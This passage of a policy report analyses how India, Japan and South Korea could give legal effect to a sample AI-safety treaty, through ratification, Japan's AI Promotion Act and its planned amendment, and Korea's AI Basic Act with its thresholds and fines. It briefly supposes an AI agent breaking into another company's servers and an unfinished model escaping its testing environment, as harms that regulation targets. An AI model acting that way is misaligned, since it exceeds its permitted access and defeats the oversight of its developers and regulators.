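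These long intervals are a poor measure of how fast Parliament can work. It passed the aircraft bill within two months of receiving it in February 2025, after governments had left the matter unresolved since 2008. The ship-recycling bill became law 18 days after its introduction, with support from shipbreaking yards that expected it to bring them more business. An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority in each house, and the President can call a joint sitting if the houses disagree. How soon an AI statute followed ratification would depend mostly on how much the government wanted it.

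### Whether Parliament and the states should have a say

TRIPS is also the critics' main example of a treaty that bypassed Parliament. According to the National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution, a 40-member all-party parliamentary committee examined the draft in 1993 and opposed all the main terms, including 20-year patents and product patents on medicines. The government signed the practically unchanged agreement in 1994 without consulting the committee again. Parliament could in theory have refused to pass the patent laws, but that would have left India in breach of the agreement, and the Commission thought that rejecting a treaty the government had already made would be embarrassing.

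The same year, the petitioners in *P.B. Samant v Union of India* asked the Bombay High Court to stop the government from signing the world trade deal without the states' consent, because it dealt with agriculture, irrigation and other state subjects. The court said that if Parliament may legislate on those subjects to carry out a treaty, the government may sign the treaty. The Commission disagreed, because Article 73 generally keeps the Union executive out of matters on which the states can legislate.

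The High Court's answer is more convincing, since signing a treaty does not by itself change the law in any state. The states lose control later, if Parliament legislates under Article 253. Their only formal voice then is in the upper house, where state legislatures elect most of the members.

Members of Parliament have tried several times to change the system. In 1993 George Fernandes proposed a bill that would have required treaties to get the votes of at least half the members of each house and the approval of most legislatures in at least half the states. The lower house never considered it. M.A. Baby gave notice in 1992 of a bill that would have required both houses to approve every agreement with a foreign country, including loans. The upper house debated it in 1997.

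The Commission's own, more practical plan was for Parliament to pass a law creating a committee of 10 to 15 members from all parties. The government would send the committee every proposed treaty with a statement of its likely effects, and the committee would have four weeks to decide whether Parliament should consider it. Minor agreements could go ahead without a vote, while Parliament would take part in major trade treaties from the negotiating stage. Parliament has not passed such a law.

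Pranab Mukherjee, later India's president, defended the present system in the 1997 debate. He recalled that the US Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had helped write. He also doubted that Parliament would have approved the agreement with Bangladesh on sharing the Ganges waters. He said Parliament already passed budgets worth billions of rupees without discussion, so it could hardly examine every treaty.

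Mukherjee's argument is strongest for an agreement that the government can carry out by itself, such as one on releasing river water. It is weaker for a treaty that needs a statute, because ratifying quickly may only put India in breach sooner. The Commission's four weeks would add little to the time an AI treaty takes, and ministers could learn early from them whether the implementing bill was likely to pass. Ministers could also wait for the statute before ratifying, as the Commission reports that Australia does.

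### The five duties in India

If the Cabinet ratified the sample agreement now, India would owe all five duties to the other parties, but developers would not be legally bound to India to carry them out. The agreement would not need a constitutional amendment because it transfers no territory.

Compulsory reporting and testing would restrict how companies do business, so both need an Act or rules made under one, most obviously the Information Technology Act. A new Act could also copy the tax model and let the government put changes to the treaty's threshold into effect by notification. If the parties lowered the threshold, the ministry could extend the duties to more developers within days, although under the *Nestle* ruling the change would bind nobody until the notification was issued.

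An order to stop a training run would interfere with both property and the freedom to carry on a business, so the power to issue one also needs legislation. An ordinance could create that power in a day if Parliament were in recess. If both houses were sitting when the danger appeared, the government would have to pass a bill, and even the ship-recycling law took 18 days, far longer than the agreement's 72 hours.

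Export licensing needs the least new law, since India already controls exports by statute. The government can invite foreign inspectors into its own data centres, but to make private operators admit them it needs a statute like the one Parliament passed for chemical weapons inspectors in 2000. The police answer to state governments, but Article 256 of the Constitution lets the Union government direct a state to ensure compliance with an Act of Parliament.

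The government could also impose some of these duties by contract. Its IndiaAI Mission gives selected developers, including Sarvam, subsidised use of AI chips, and the government could make that support conditional on reporting, testing and even a duty to pause. This would need no new law, but it would bind only the companies that accepted the support.

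## Carrying AI commitments through Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and its last provisions took effect on 1 September, but no official can fine a developer under it. Most of its 28 articles give tasks to the government. One Asia Lawyers Group's *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026) finds that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. The Cabinet can use the Act to pass an international request on to developers within weeks. Making the request compulsory would require something like the amendment that a government working group outlined in November 2026.

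### The tools in the present Act

The Act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. A treaty commitment accepted there therefore simultaneously reaches the ministers who regulate telecoms, finance and exports. Under Article 25 of the Act, the headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask private companies for help when "particularly necessary", but the Japanese text uses a weaker verb for requests to companies than for requests to public bodies.

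The headquarters also drafts a basic plan for AI, which the Cabinet adopts without a Diet vote. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026, so it could add a new international commitment to the plan quickly. But the plan directs ministries and cannot impose duties on companies. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026), prepared for the July revision, commits the government to using its investigation powers more quickly and continuing to review the Act. It also keeps the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which helps explain why the amendment is so narrow.

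Three other articles matter for a treaty:

- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines that follow "the purport of the international norms".
- Article 7 says businesses that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with government measures.
- Article 16 tells the government to collect information on AI research and use, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds.

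Under Article 6, research institutes need only "endeavor to cooperate". A laboratory that trains a large model but sells nothing could claim this lighter duty. Neither duty carries a penalty, so the difference has no practical effect now, but it would matter if the Diet added penalties without changing the definitions.

### How the Hiroshima code reaches a company

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct shows how the Act can support a voluntary commitment without making it binding. On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 on the proper development and use of AI. Ministries keep their more detailed guidance consistent with it, including the AI Guidelines for Business, whose latest version dates from 31 March 2026. The business guidelines direct developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima principles and code. If a developer ignores them, the Act allows officials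 only to make enquiries under Article 16, advise the developer to change course and remind it of its duty to cooperate.

A new commitment could follow the same path. If the governments behind the code decided to ask for reports of training runs above 10^26 operations, the headquarters could revise its guideline without the Diet's approval, and the ministries could revise theirs. Developers in Japan would then have an official request with a stated threshold and perhaps a reporting form.

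Japan has dealt with training data similarly. According to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, the government urges developers, in draft rules that are not legally binding, to disclose how they collect data.

### Why guidance works, and when it fails

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining administrative guidance. But a company that declines may later need a licence, subsidy or contract from the same ministry.

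The best-known example predates that Act. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to reduce the company's quota of imported coking coal, and Sumitomo complied.

The government has some leverage over AI developers. NTT and SoftBank are telecoms companies, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with their regulator. The government is also a large customer. Its AI platform, Gennai, serves about 180,000 officials, and a developer that wants its model on the platform has a reason to answer the Cabinet Office's letters.

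The courts limit how much pressure officials can apply. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Tokyo could delay a building permit while the builder was still willing to negotiate with the neighbours, but normally not once the builder had clearly refused. In 1989 it upheld the criminal conviction of the mayor of Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, who had refused water to an apartment developer for ignoring the city's guidance. A ministry that held up an unrelated telecoms licence to make a company pause a training run would be taking a similar risk.

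The Cabinet Office's working group on the AI Act recorded in a draft of 18 November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with an investigation under Article 16, which relies on voluntary cooperation. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Outline of AI Act Review Limits Penalties* (2026) reports that the draft names neither the companies nor the investigation, so it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were. But the Act gives the government no power to compel an answer, even if the only company to refuse runs the country's most capable model.

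Members of the working group also doubted that Article 16 covers the right cases. They noted that its provision on misuse assumes someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. For a training run, officials could instead use the article's opening words, which cover information about trends in AI research, to ask a developer how large its next model will be, but the developer is free not to reply.

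### From the first meeting to the outline

Pressure for stronger powers had been growing since the spring. In May 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed combining binding and voluntary rules in a white paper, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan was reviewing the AI Act and related laws.

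By then the working group had met once. Its seven members include two law professors, a computer scientist, two practising lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. George Shishido, a constitutional scholar at the University of Tokyo, chairs it.

At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that existing industry-specific laws regulate how people use AI but not how models are developed and tested, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duty and Penalty-Backed Orders* (2026). Someone suggested emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake. Others warned against using an AI law for every risk, and said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them. Members also worried that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms.

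On 11 November the officials who support the group proposed a scope for binding rules. They divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specific dangers and all others. Only high-performance systems that pose a specific danger would need binding rules. For those cases they proposed a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. The group heard from six companies the same day.

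The members considered a fuller draft on 18 November by circulating papers instead of meeting. It gave the AI Safety Institute a larger role and explained how the penalties would work. The government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of the bill on 27 November. The group had taken 30 days from its first meeting, which is fast for a Japanese advisory body.

### What providers would have to do

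The bill would cover providers of AI services that are powerful enough to play a central part in causing serious harm. The 18 November draft limited the harms to cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behavior that seriously disrupts society. The government has not yet said how it will measure performance. Papers for the working group compared the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations with California's 10^26. A member argued that Japan should also test what a model can do, because as methods improve, developers will need less computing power to achieve the same ability.

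Covered providers would have to take measures against those harms. IT Home's *Japan Plans to Revise Its AI Law* (2026) relays two examples from Kyodo News. A provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. Filtering users' questions would not be enough to comply with the second, because it concerns what an AI agent does by itself.

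A provider would also have to report serious incidents. Separately, the government could demand information when serious harm had happened or might happen. This power would fill the gap that members saw in Article 16, since officials could use it before anyone was hurt.

If the government found a provider's measures inadequate, it could recommend changes and then order them. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries the Jiji Press report on the outline, says the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The draft of 18 November says explicitly that Japan should cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. A company that only builds another firm's model into its own product would probably not have the full duty, because under the draft the model's provider is expected to deal with the danger.

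It is easier to write a law that covers foreign companies than to punish them under it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and paying customers in Japan, so they have something to lose. In 2022 the Justice Ministry pressed 48 foreign technology companies to register in Japan, as company law already required, and Google and Meta were among those that did. A developer with no office in Japan that gives its model away for download would be much harder to punish. A member had raised such open-weight models at the first meeting.

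Japan's AI Safety Institute would assess the technical questions. The government founded it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the trade ministry. It evaluates models and publishes advice on testing, but cannot require anyone to provide a model. Under the July plan, it would recruit more specialists and actively evaluate powerful models that could threaten national security. The draft of 18 November would expand its role by law but does not specify how far. For a treaty, the most useful addition would be a right to test a model before release, since officials need evidence before they can tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate.

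### Penalties for disobeying an order

The working group chose what it calls indirect penalties. Suppose a company releases a model that readily helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Under the proposed system, the government would demand information from the company and could punish a refusal. If the safeguards turned out to be poor, the government would recommend better ones, then order them, and the company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. Releasing the model or failing to install a safeguard would not itself be an offence.

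(The draft's explanation also mentions penalties for ignoring a recommendation. Its list of provisions attaches them only to reporting duties and orders, and Kyodo describes the same sequence.)

Nobody can yet define adequate safety measures for advanced AI precisely enough for a criminal court. This approach solves that problem because an order can name the model, the fault and the deadline, so a judge need only decide whether the company obeyed. It also protects a company that made an honest mistake about a new danger.

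The drawback is that a careless company risks little until officials notice it. It could skip expensive tests, wait for a recommendation and then comply without penalty. The working group accepted this because it thought direct penalties on AI research and use were inappropriate. A middle course would have been to punish a few clear failures directly, such as hiding a serious incident. Punishing a breach of the reporting duty may come close to that, if the bill requires companies to report incidents even when officials have not demanded a report.

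Japan's personal data law has a similar sequence, and it can be slow. In July 2022 the Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that the operator of a website mapping the addresses of bankrupt people take it down. It issued an order in November and filed a criminal complaint the following January. The operator was unusually hard to find, so this is close to a worst case, but even a fraction of that time would be too long for a dangerous training run. The same law also lets the Commission issue an urgent order without first making a recommendation, but none of the provisions listed in the November drafts allows such an order for AI.

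### How large the penalties might be

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, about 628,000 dollars, for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could also inspect companies' premises, publish the names of those that disobey and penalise false reports, according to the article. The figures are unconfirmed. Neither the Jiji report nor Kyodo's, as relayed by IT Home, gives amounts or mentions inspections, and the working group's draft of 18 November contains no maximum penalties.

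These penalties are plausible, though, because the personal data law sets the same maximums for disobeying the Commission: 100 million yen for a company and a year in prison for a person. Officials drafting a new offence usually look for an existing one of similar seriousness, and this one would be an obvious choice.

A fine of that size would hardly matter to a frontier developer. The training run described earlier uses 30,000 chips for 96 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, it costs 138 million dollars, and the maximum fine is less than half of one per cent of that. According to the working group's papers, California can impose civil penalties of up to a million dollars, while the European Union's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The risk of prison would worry the managers of a Japanese subsidiary more than the fine would worry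 its parent company. Many firms would also obey to avoid a public dispute with the government of a large market.

### What the companies asked for

Three of the six companies' submissions are directly relevant to how the law would fit an international agreement. The papers from OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI are not public.

Anthropic Japan told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding duties it proposed included reporting serious incidents and submitting a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation of a model and one report to satisfy several countries, and proposed that a report filed under the Hiroshima Process should count towards the Japanese legal duty. A treaty could achieve this with a common form, which would be a real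 saving for large developers and make the reports easier for governments to compare.

Google wanted lighter regulation. It advised against a "rigid" approach to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. It proposed limiting incident reports mainly to events that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and including them in existing reports on cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size, nationality or policy on releasing model weights.

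SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, was chiefly concerned about fairness to domestic firms. It argued that if the law did not cover services run from servers abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would carry the whole burden. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

The draft of 18 November partly addressed all three. It included promises of consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets and no duplicate reporting, and it covered foreign services. The government did not accept Google's narrow view of when it may ask questions, as the draft allowed officials to demand information before damage occurred. Google's objection to duties before release matters more for the sample agreement, because it conflicts with the testing duty. If a test finds a dangerous ability only after release, millions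 of people may already be able to use the model, or anyone may be able to download it.

### The five duties under the Act and the bill

The present Act would let Japan ask for most of what the sample agreement requires, and the bill would let it compel some of those things if it follows the outline.

| Duty | Present Act | Bill based on the outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | A request under Article 16 | Compulsory incident reports and answers to official demands; no routine report of a training run |
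| Testing | Voluntary guidelines | Partly covered by the safety duty; no stated test before release |
| Stopping | A request to pause | Orders about the safety of a service; no clear power over training |
| Export licensing | Nothing | Nothing, since the foreign exchange law governs exports |
| Inspection | A visit if the operator agrees | Perhaps Japanese inspectors; no right of entry for foreign ones |

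The main gap is that the bill focuses on services that people in Japan use, and a model still in training has no users. OpenAI would presumably fall under the law because of ChatGPT, but that would not necessarily let Japan demand a report on every training run OpenAI starts, or order one to stop. The draft also says that regulating AI development itself would be inappropriate. A government could argue that an unfinished model which has broken out of its testing environment threatens serious harm, and demand information about it. It would have a weaker case for doing so with an ordinary run that had only passed 10^26 operations.

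Testing fits better, because a provider cannot know whether its model will refuse to explain a biological weapon without asking it. The safety duty would therefore require some testing in practice. But the duty might apply too late. Faisal reports that the government would designate providers partly by the size of their user base. If the duties began only with designation, a new company could release its first powerful model before it had enough users for the law to apply.

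Drafters could close most of these gaps with a few clauses. The bill could require a report within 30 days from anyone in Japan whose training run passes a threshold set by Cabinet order, which the Cabinet could change to match a treaty. It could require tests before release and let the AI Safety Institute set the standard. It could also allow an urgent order to stop a run without a prior recommendation. The Administrative Procedure Act normally gives a company a chance to explain itself before an order, but makes an exception when the public interest requires urgent action.

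The reporting clause would be the easiest to add because it places little burden on developers. The power to stop a run would meet more resistance because it contradicts the policy that the working group endorsed on 18 November.

### When the bill could take effect

The government has said only that it wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal gives the date as the 2027 ordinary session, which fits the other evidence. According to an earlier IT Home article, Kyodo reported in November that the government would publish its whole reform plan by the end of the year. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI and Digital Reform Council Holds First Meeting* (2026) reports that in October the government already expected its work on stronger AI governance to take shape after the New Year.

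Fukuoka's *Reading the New AI Act* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, gives the early dates for the 2025 AI Promotion Act. A study group began work on 2 August 2024 and published a draft report on 26 December. In January 2025, the Cabinet Office was explaining the bill article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February, 64 days after the draft report.

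If the same interval follows the outline of 27 November, the bill would be submitted on 30 January 2027. That is probably too early, because officials must now define who is covered, what counts as a serious incident and which failures are crimes, whereas the 2025 bill created no offences. The dates in the table are based on an assumed submission date of 26 February and otherwise follow the pace of the 2025 Act.

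| Step | 2025 Act | Amendment at the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill submitted | 28 February 2025 | 26 February 2027 |
| Lower house passes it | 24 April 2025 | 22 April 2027 |
| Diet enacts it | 28 May 2025 | 26 May 2027 |
| Promulgation | 4 June 2025 | 2 June 2027 |
| Full force | 1 September 2025 | 30 August 2027 |

The 89 days that the AI Promotion Act took in 2025 also look realistic for a bill with sanctions. The Cabinet approved a revision of the personal data law on 7 April 2026, according to Miyake & Partners' *The Personal Data Bill and Generative AI* (2026). The bill created a new system of financial penalties for some violations, and the upper house completed its passage on 10 July, 94 days after Cabinet approval, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports.

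A hostile upper house could still disrupt this schedule by not voting on the bill. If the lower house passed the bill on 22 April, it could not treat the upper house's failure to vote as a rejection until 21 June. A session that opened on 22 January would end on 20 June, so the government would need an extension.

The last line of the table is the least reliable. The 2025 Act needed three months mainly for the government to set up the headquarters. This time ministries must write rules on performance and user numbers, consult the public and give providers time to prepare. When the Diet amended the personal data law in June 2020, heavier penalties took effect after six months, but most of the new duties did not apply until April 2022. On that evidence, officials could issue their first binding order to an AI provider in late 2027 if the government hurried, but 2028 is more likely.

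A treaty signed in 2027 would probably come too late to shape the bill. The government could easily add the missing clauses on training runs before February. After submitting the bill, it would have to amend it in the Diet or introduce a second one, and a second bill would probably take another year.

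## Carrying AI commitments through South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already has the kind of law that Japan is still drafting. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act lets the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) demand documents from an AI company, order it to correct a violation and fine it for disobeying. The government could also lower the Act's computing threshold to match a treaty, which would take two to four months and would not need the Assembly's approval. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the Act does not clearly authorize the government to stop a training run.

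### Who has duties under the Act

The Act covers businesses that develop and provide AI, and businesses that offer products or services containing it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The words "and provide" matter for a treaty on training because a laboratory that trains a large model but never offers AI to anyone may fall outside the Act.

Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label AI-generated output. These transparency duties have little to do with the sample agreement.

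Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI, systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas of use. Article 2, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, loans and hiring, and allows a presidential decree to add others. The duties in these articles depend on how a model is used, so they can apply to a model used by a hospital but not to the same model used by an advertising agency.

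Article 32 is the one that matters most for frontier developers. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a large AI system, to set up a system for monitoring and handling accidents, and to submit the results to the minister. ZDNet Korea's *Frontier AI Comes Under Regulation* (2026) gives the three conditions in the enforcement decree, all of which a system must meet:

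- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

Article 32 refers only to the amount of computation. The government added the other two conditions in the decree, so it can remove them by decree.

When the Act took effect, ministry officials reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions, and no public count seems to have followed. This is a little surprising because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Either the ministry did not accept such estimates, or it thought Grok 4 failed one of the other conditions.

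Korean developers are still well below the threshold. SK Telecom presented a 519-billion-parameter model in December 2025, but it uses only about 33 billion parameters per token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

The Act therefore needs to reach foreign companies. Article 4 applies it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 36 requires larger foreign businesses without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, who submits the safety results under Article 32, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A business needs a representative if its worldwide sales reach a trillion won, its AI sales reach 10 billion won or its services average a million Korean users a day.

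Article 4 also excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security. A general-purpose model that the army buys would still be subject to the Act, unlike a model trained only for the army.

### From a suspicion to a fine

According to Shin & Kim, the minister can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40 after receiving a complaint or learning of a possible violation of the transparency, safety or high-impact duties. Officials can demand documents and enter the company's premises. If they find a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

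Article 43 allows fines only when a company fails to give the advance notice required by the transparency rules, fails to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeys a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A developer that never assesses the risks of a covered model breaks Article 32, but it cannot be fined for this unless it also disobeys a corrective order. Japan's working group chose the same sequence for its own bill. Korea's Article 43 does not cover refusing to hand over documents either, so the minister would apparently have to order the company to cooperate before fining it.

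The maximum fine is very small for a frontier developer. It equals about 20 minutes of the 30,000-chip training run described earlier, which costs 60,000 dollars an hour. The fine that Japan is reportedly considering is 30 times larger. The Korean Act also has no daily penalty for a company that keeps disobeying. Its criminal provision, Article 42, protects secrets that members of the national AI council learn in office and does not apply to developers' safety failures.

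South Korean law allows much larger fines than those in the AI Basic Act. In August 2025 the country's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won over a data leak, nearly 4,500 times the Act's maximum. The National Assembly could adopt a similar penalty for AI.

### What each level of rule can change

A minister can settle some details by notice, the president must change others by decree, and the rest need a vote in the Assembly.

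| Instrument | What it can change | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministerial notice | How to count operations, carry out the safety duties and submit results | At least 20 days of public notice, normally |
| Presidential decree | The 10^26 threshold, the two other conditions, new high-impact areas, which foreign firms need a representative | 71 days for the first decree; 61 days planned for its 2026 amendment |
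| Act of the Assembly | New duties, larger fines, a power to stop training | 30 days from committee vote to final vote in 2024; over four years from the first bill |

The decree periods run from the opening of public comments to entry into force. The ministry published a first draft of the original decree in September 2025, two months before it opened the formal comment period, so a government drafting a decree from scratch would need longer than these periods. The dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

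The OECD records that the Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act before the committee vote on 26 November 2024. The companies then had more than a year to prepare. The Assembly can act faster under government pressure, as when it passed the special Act on American investment 106 days after the bill was introduced.

In August 2026, the ministry was preparing its most important notice, which would set out how companies must carry out Article 32. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, described and criticised the draft in its *Comments on the Draft Notice on AI Safety Duties* (2026).

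Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within seven days of that report, it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days it would have to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repetition. BSA compares this with California, where a developer generally has 15 days to report and faces a 24-hour limit only if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. BSA wants a longer first deadline and no fixed date for the final report.

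The 24-hour limit is easier to defend than BSA acknowledges, because companies need only tell the ministry in the first report that something has happened. BSA's objection to the definition of an accident is stronger. The draft includes harm to basic rights, and the Korean Constitution protects reputation and property as well as life. If a covered chatbot malfunctioned and insulted a politician, that could arguably be a reportable accident. If companies reported every such case, officials would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

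BSA also asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a study group the ministry set up in March 2026 had finished reviewing the Act. BSA belongs to the group and expects it to ask whether total computation is still the right test. The answer also matters for an international agreement, because if South Korea dropped its compute threshold just as other governments adopted one by treaty, it would have to restore its own.

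### Lowering the threshold to match a treaty

If South Korea had joined the sample agreement and the parties lowered the reporting threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the ministry would draft an amendment to the decree and publish it for about 40 days of comment. It would also send the amendment for regulatory review, which is required for new or stricter burdens on business. The Ministry of Government Legislation would check the amendment, and the State Council would approve it before the president signed it.

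If the comment period opened on 1 April 2027 and the amendment moved as fast as the one planned for 2026, the new threshold would apply from 1 June. Rules that impose duties normally take effect at least 30 days after promulgation, unless there is an urgent reason to act sooner, so early July would be more realistic. The first decree took effect the day after the president signed it because the Act was about to come into force.

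The Constitution allows a decree to fill in details only within limits that an Act sets. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act lets the president choose the threshold and sets no minimum, so a figure of 10^25, which the European Union already uses, should survive a challenge. A threshold low enough to cover university projects might not survive one.

Besides changing the compute threshold, the government would have to remove the conditions on advanced technology and serious effects, because the treaty's threshold depends only on the number of operations. If those conditions stayed, a developer could pass 10^25 operations and argue that its model was not dangerous enough to report. The amended decree should also give developers of models already on sale some time to comply, since the change might bring those models under the rules.

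The ministry would then have to make its notice count operations the same way the treaty does. The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but lets companies leave out computation that did not really improve the model. BSA complains that the draft does not explain when a contribution is large enough to count. Two honest companies could therefore reach different totals for the same run.

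Fine-tuning raises a harder question about who must comply. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another buys it and adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds today's threshold. Under the draft, the second company would take on all the duties in Article 32 if its changes were "substantial", although it knows little about the original training. BSA says the second company should answer only for the risks its own changes create. That is fairer to the second company, but nobody would then have to assess the original training. It would be better for the two companies to share the duty, and for the first to be required to pass on its test results.

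Even if the threshold were cut tenfold, the SK Telecom model in the earlier calculation would need five times as much training to reach it. Most of the newly covered companies would be American, so the change might easily win support in South Korea but cause diplomatic friction. South Korea promised the United States in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. A threshold agreed by treaty would help the government answer a complaint of discrimination, especially if the United States had joined the treaty.

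### A first year without fines

The government has hardly used its new powers. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, it also covered investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim, though the ministry said it might still investigate exceptional cases such as fatal accidents. The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027. Until then the ministry will answer companies' questions through a help desk and publish guidelines, much as a Japanese ministry would.

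Amazon Web Services has praised this approach as an example for other countries, according to Sim Jae-min's *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference for Global Regulation* (2026). As a company regulated by the Act, it has an obvious reason to like a year without penalties, so its praise is weak evidence about safety. There was still a case for delaying penalties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the government's preparations during 2025 insufficient, and companies received the final decree one day before they had to follow it.

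A larger worry is whether the ministry will have enough people to supervise frontier developers once the grace period ends. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI Safety Budget 224 Times Smaller Than Performance and Infrastructure*, reports that the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, obtained the figures from the ministry.

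Much of the technical work would fall to the Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened on 27 November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis for studying risks, developing tests and supporting the duties in Article 32. The institute has no power of its own to demand a model from a developer. According to Jung Hyun-jung's *AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too* (2026), it is building a national system for evaluating AI safety. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, also wants it to help ordinary people. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November that a country moving to an AI society must give them somewhere to take new worries.

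### Amendments and Kim Seong-won's bill

The Assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. The parts of the amendment that needed detailed rules came into force on 21 July 2026. These parts are mostly about promoting AI. Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, and the government must help people who have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim's *Advance Notice of Amendments to the AI Basic Act Decree* (2026) reports that the draft decree included jobseekers and farmers in that group. Newspim's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes* (2026) describes another change, reported in October, which requires projects to share training data built with government money.

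Members filed nine further amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun's *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* (2026). Some would reduce burdens on companies, for instance by no longer requiring a label when AI has only corrected a picture's colours. Others would add duties. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and to manage the risks when it connects to outside systems. A Progressive Party bill would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

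Kim Seong-won of the opposition People Power Party introduced the most important bill for a treaty on 3 August, with nine co-sponsors. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that powerful models have already created new threats. They say the present Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for managing dangerous models or the cyberattacks they make possible.

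Under Article 32, a model is exempt from the safety duty if its developer used 9 × 10^25 operations, however good the model is at hacking into power stations. Kim's bill would let officials designate such a model because of what it can do. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, made a similar criticism of the Act at a government seminar in October. He said that neither the high-impact category nor the compute-based one could adequately manage the risks of frontier AI, as iNews24's *Safe Frontier AI Capability Is a Necessity* (2026) reports.

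Designation also has drawbacks. The government has to know that a model exists and have evidence that it is dangerous, which is difficult if the developer has not released it. Companies would also fight a label that scares off customers. A compute threshold is cruder, but a developer can apply it without waiting for an official. The sample agreement would work best if it used the threshold to require reports and designation to impose stricter duties on the few models that need them. In describing the bill, Ahn mentions no power to halt training, so the effect of designation would depend largely on what the state could do in "managing" a designated model.

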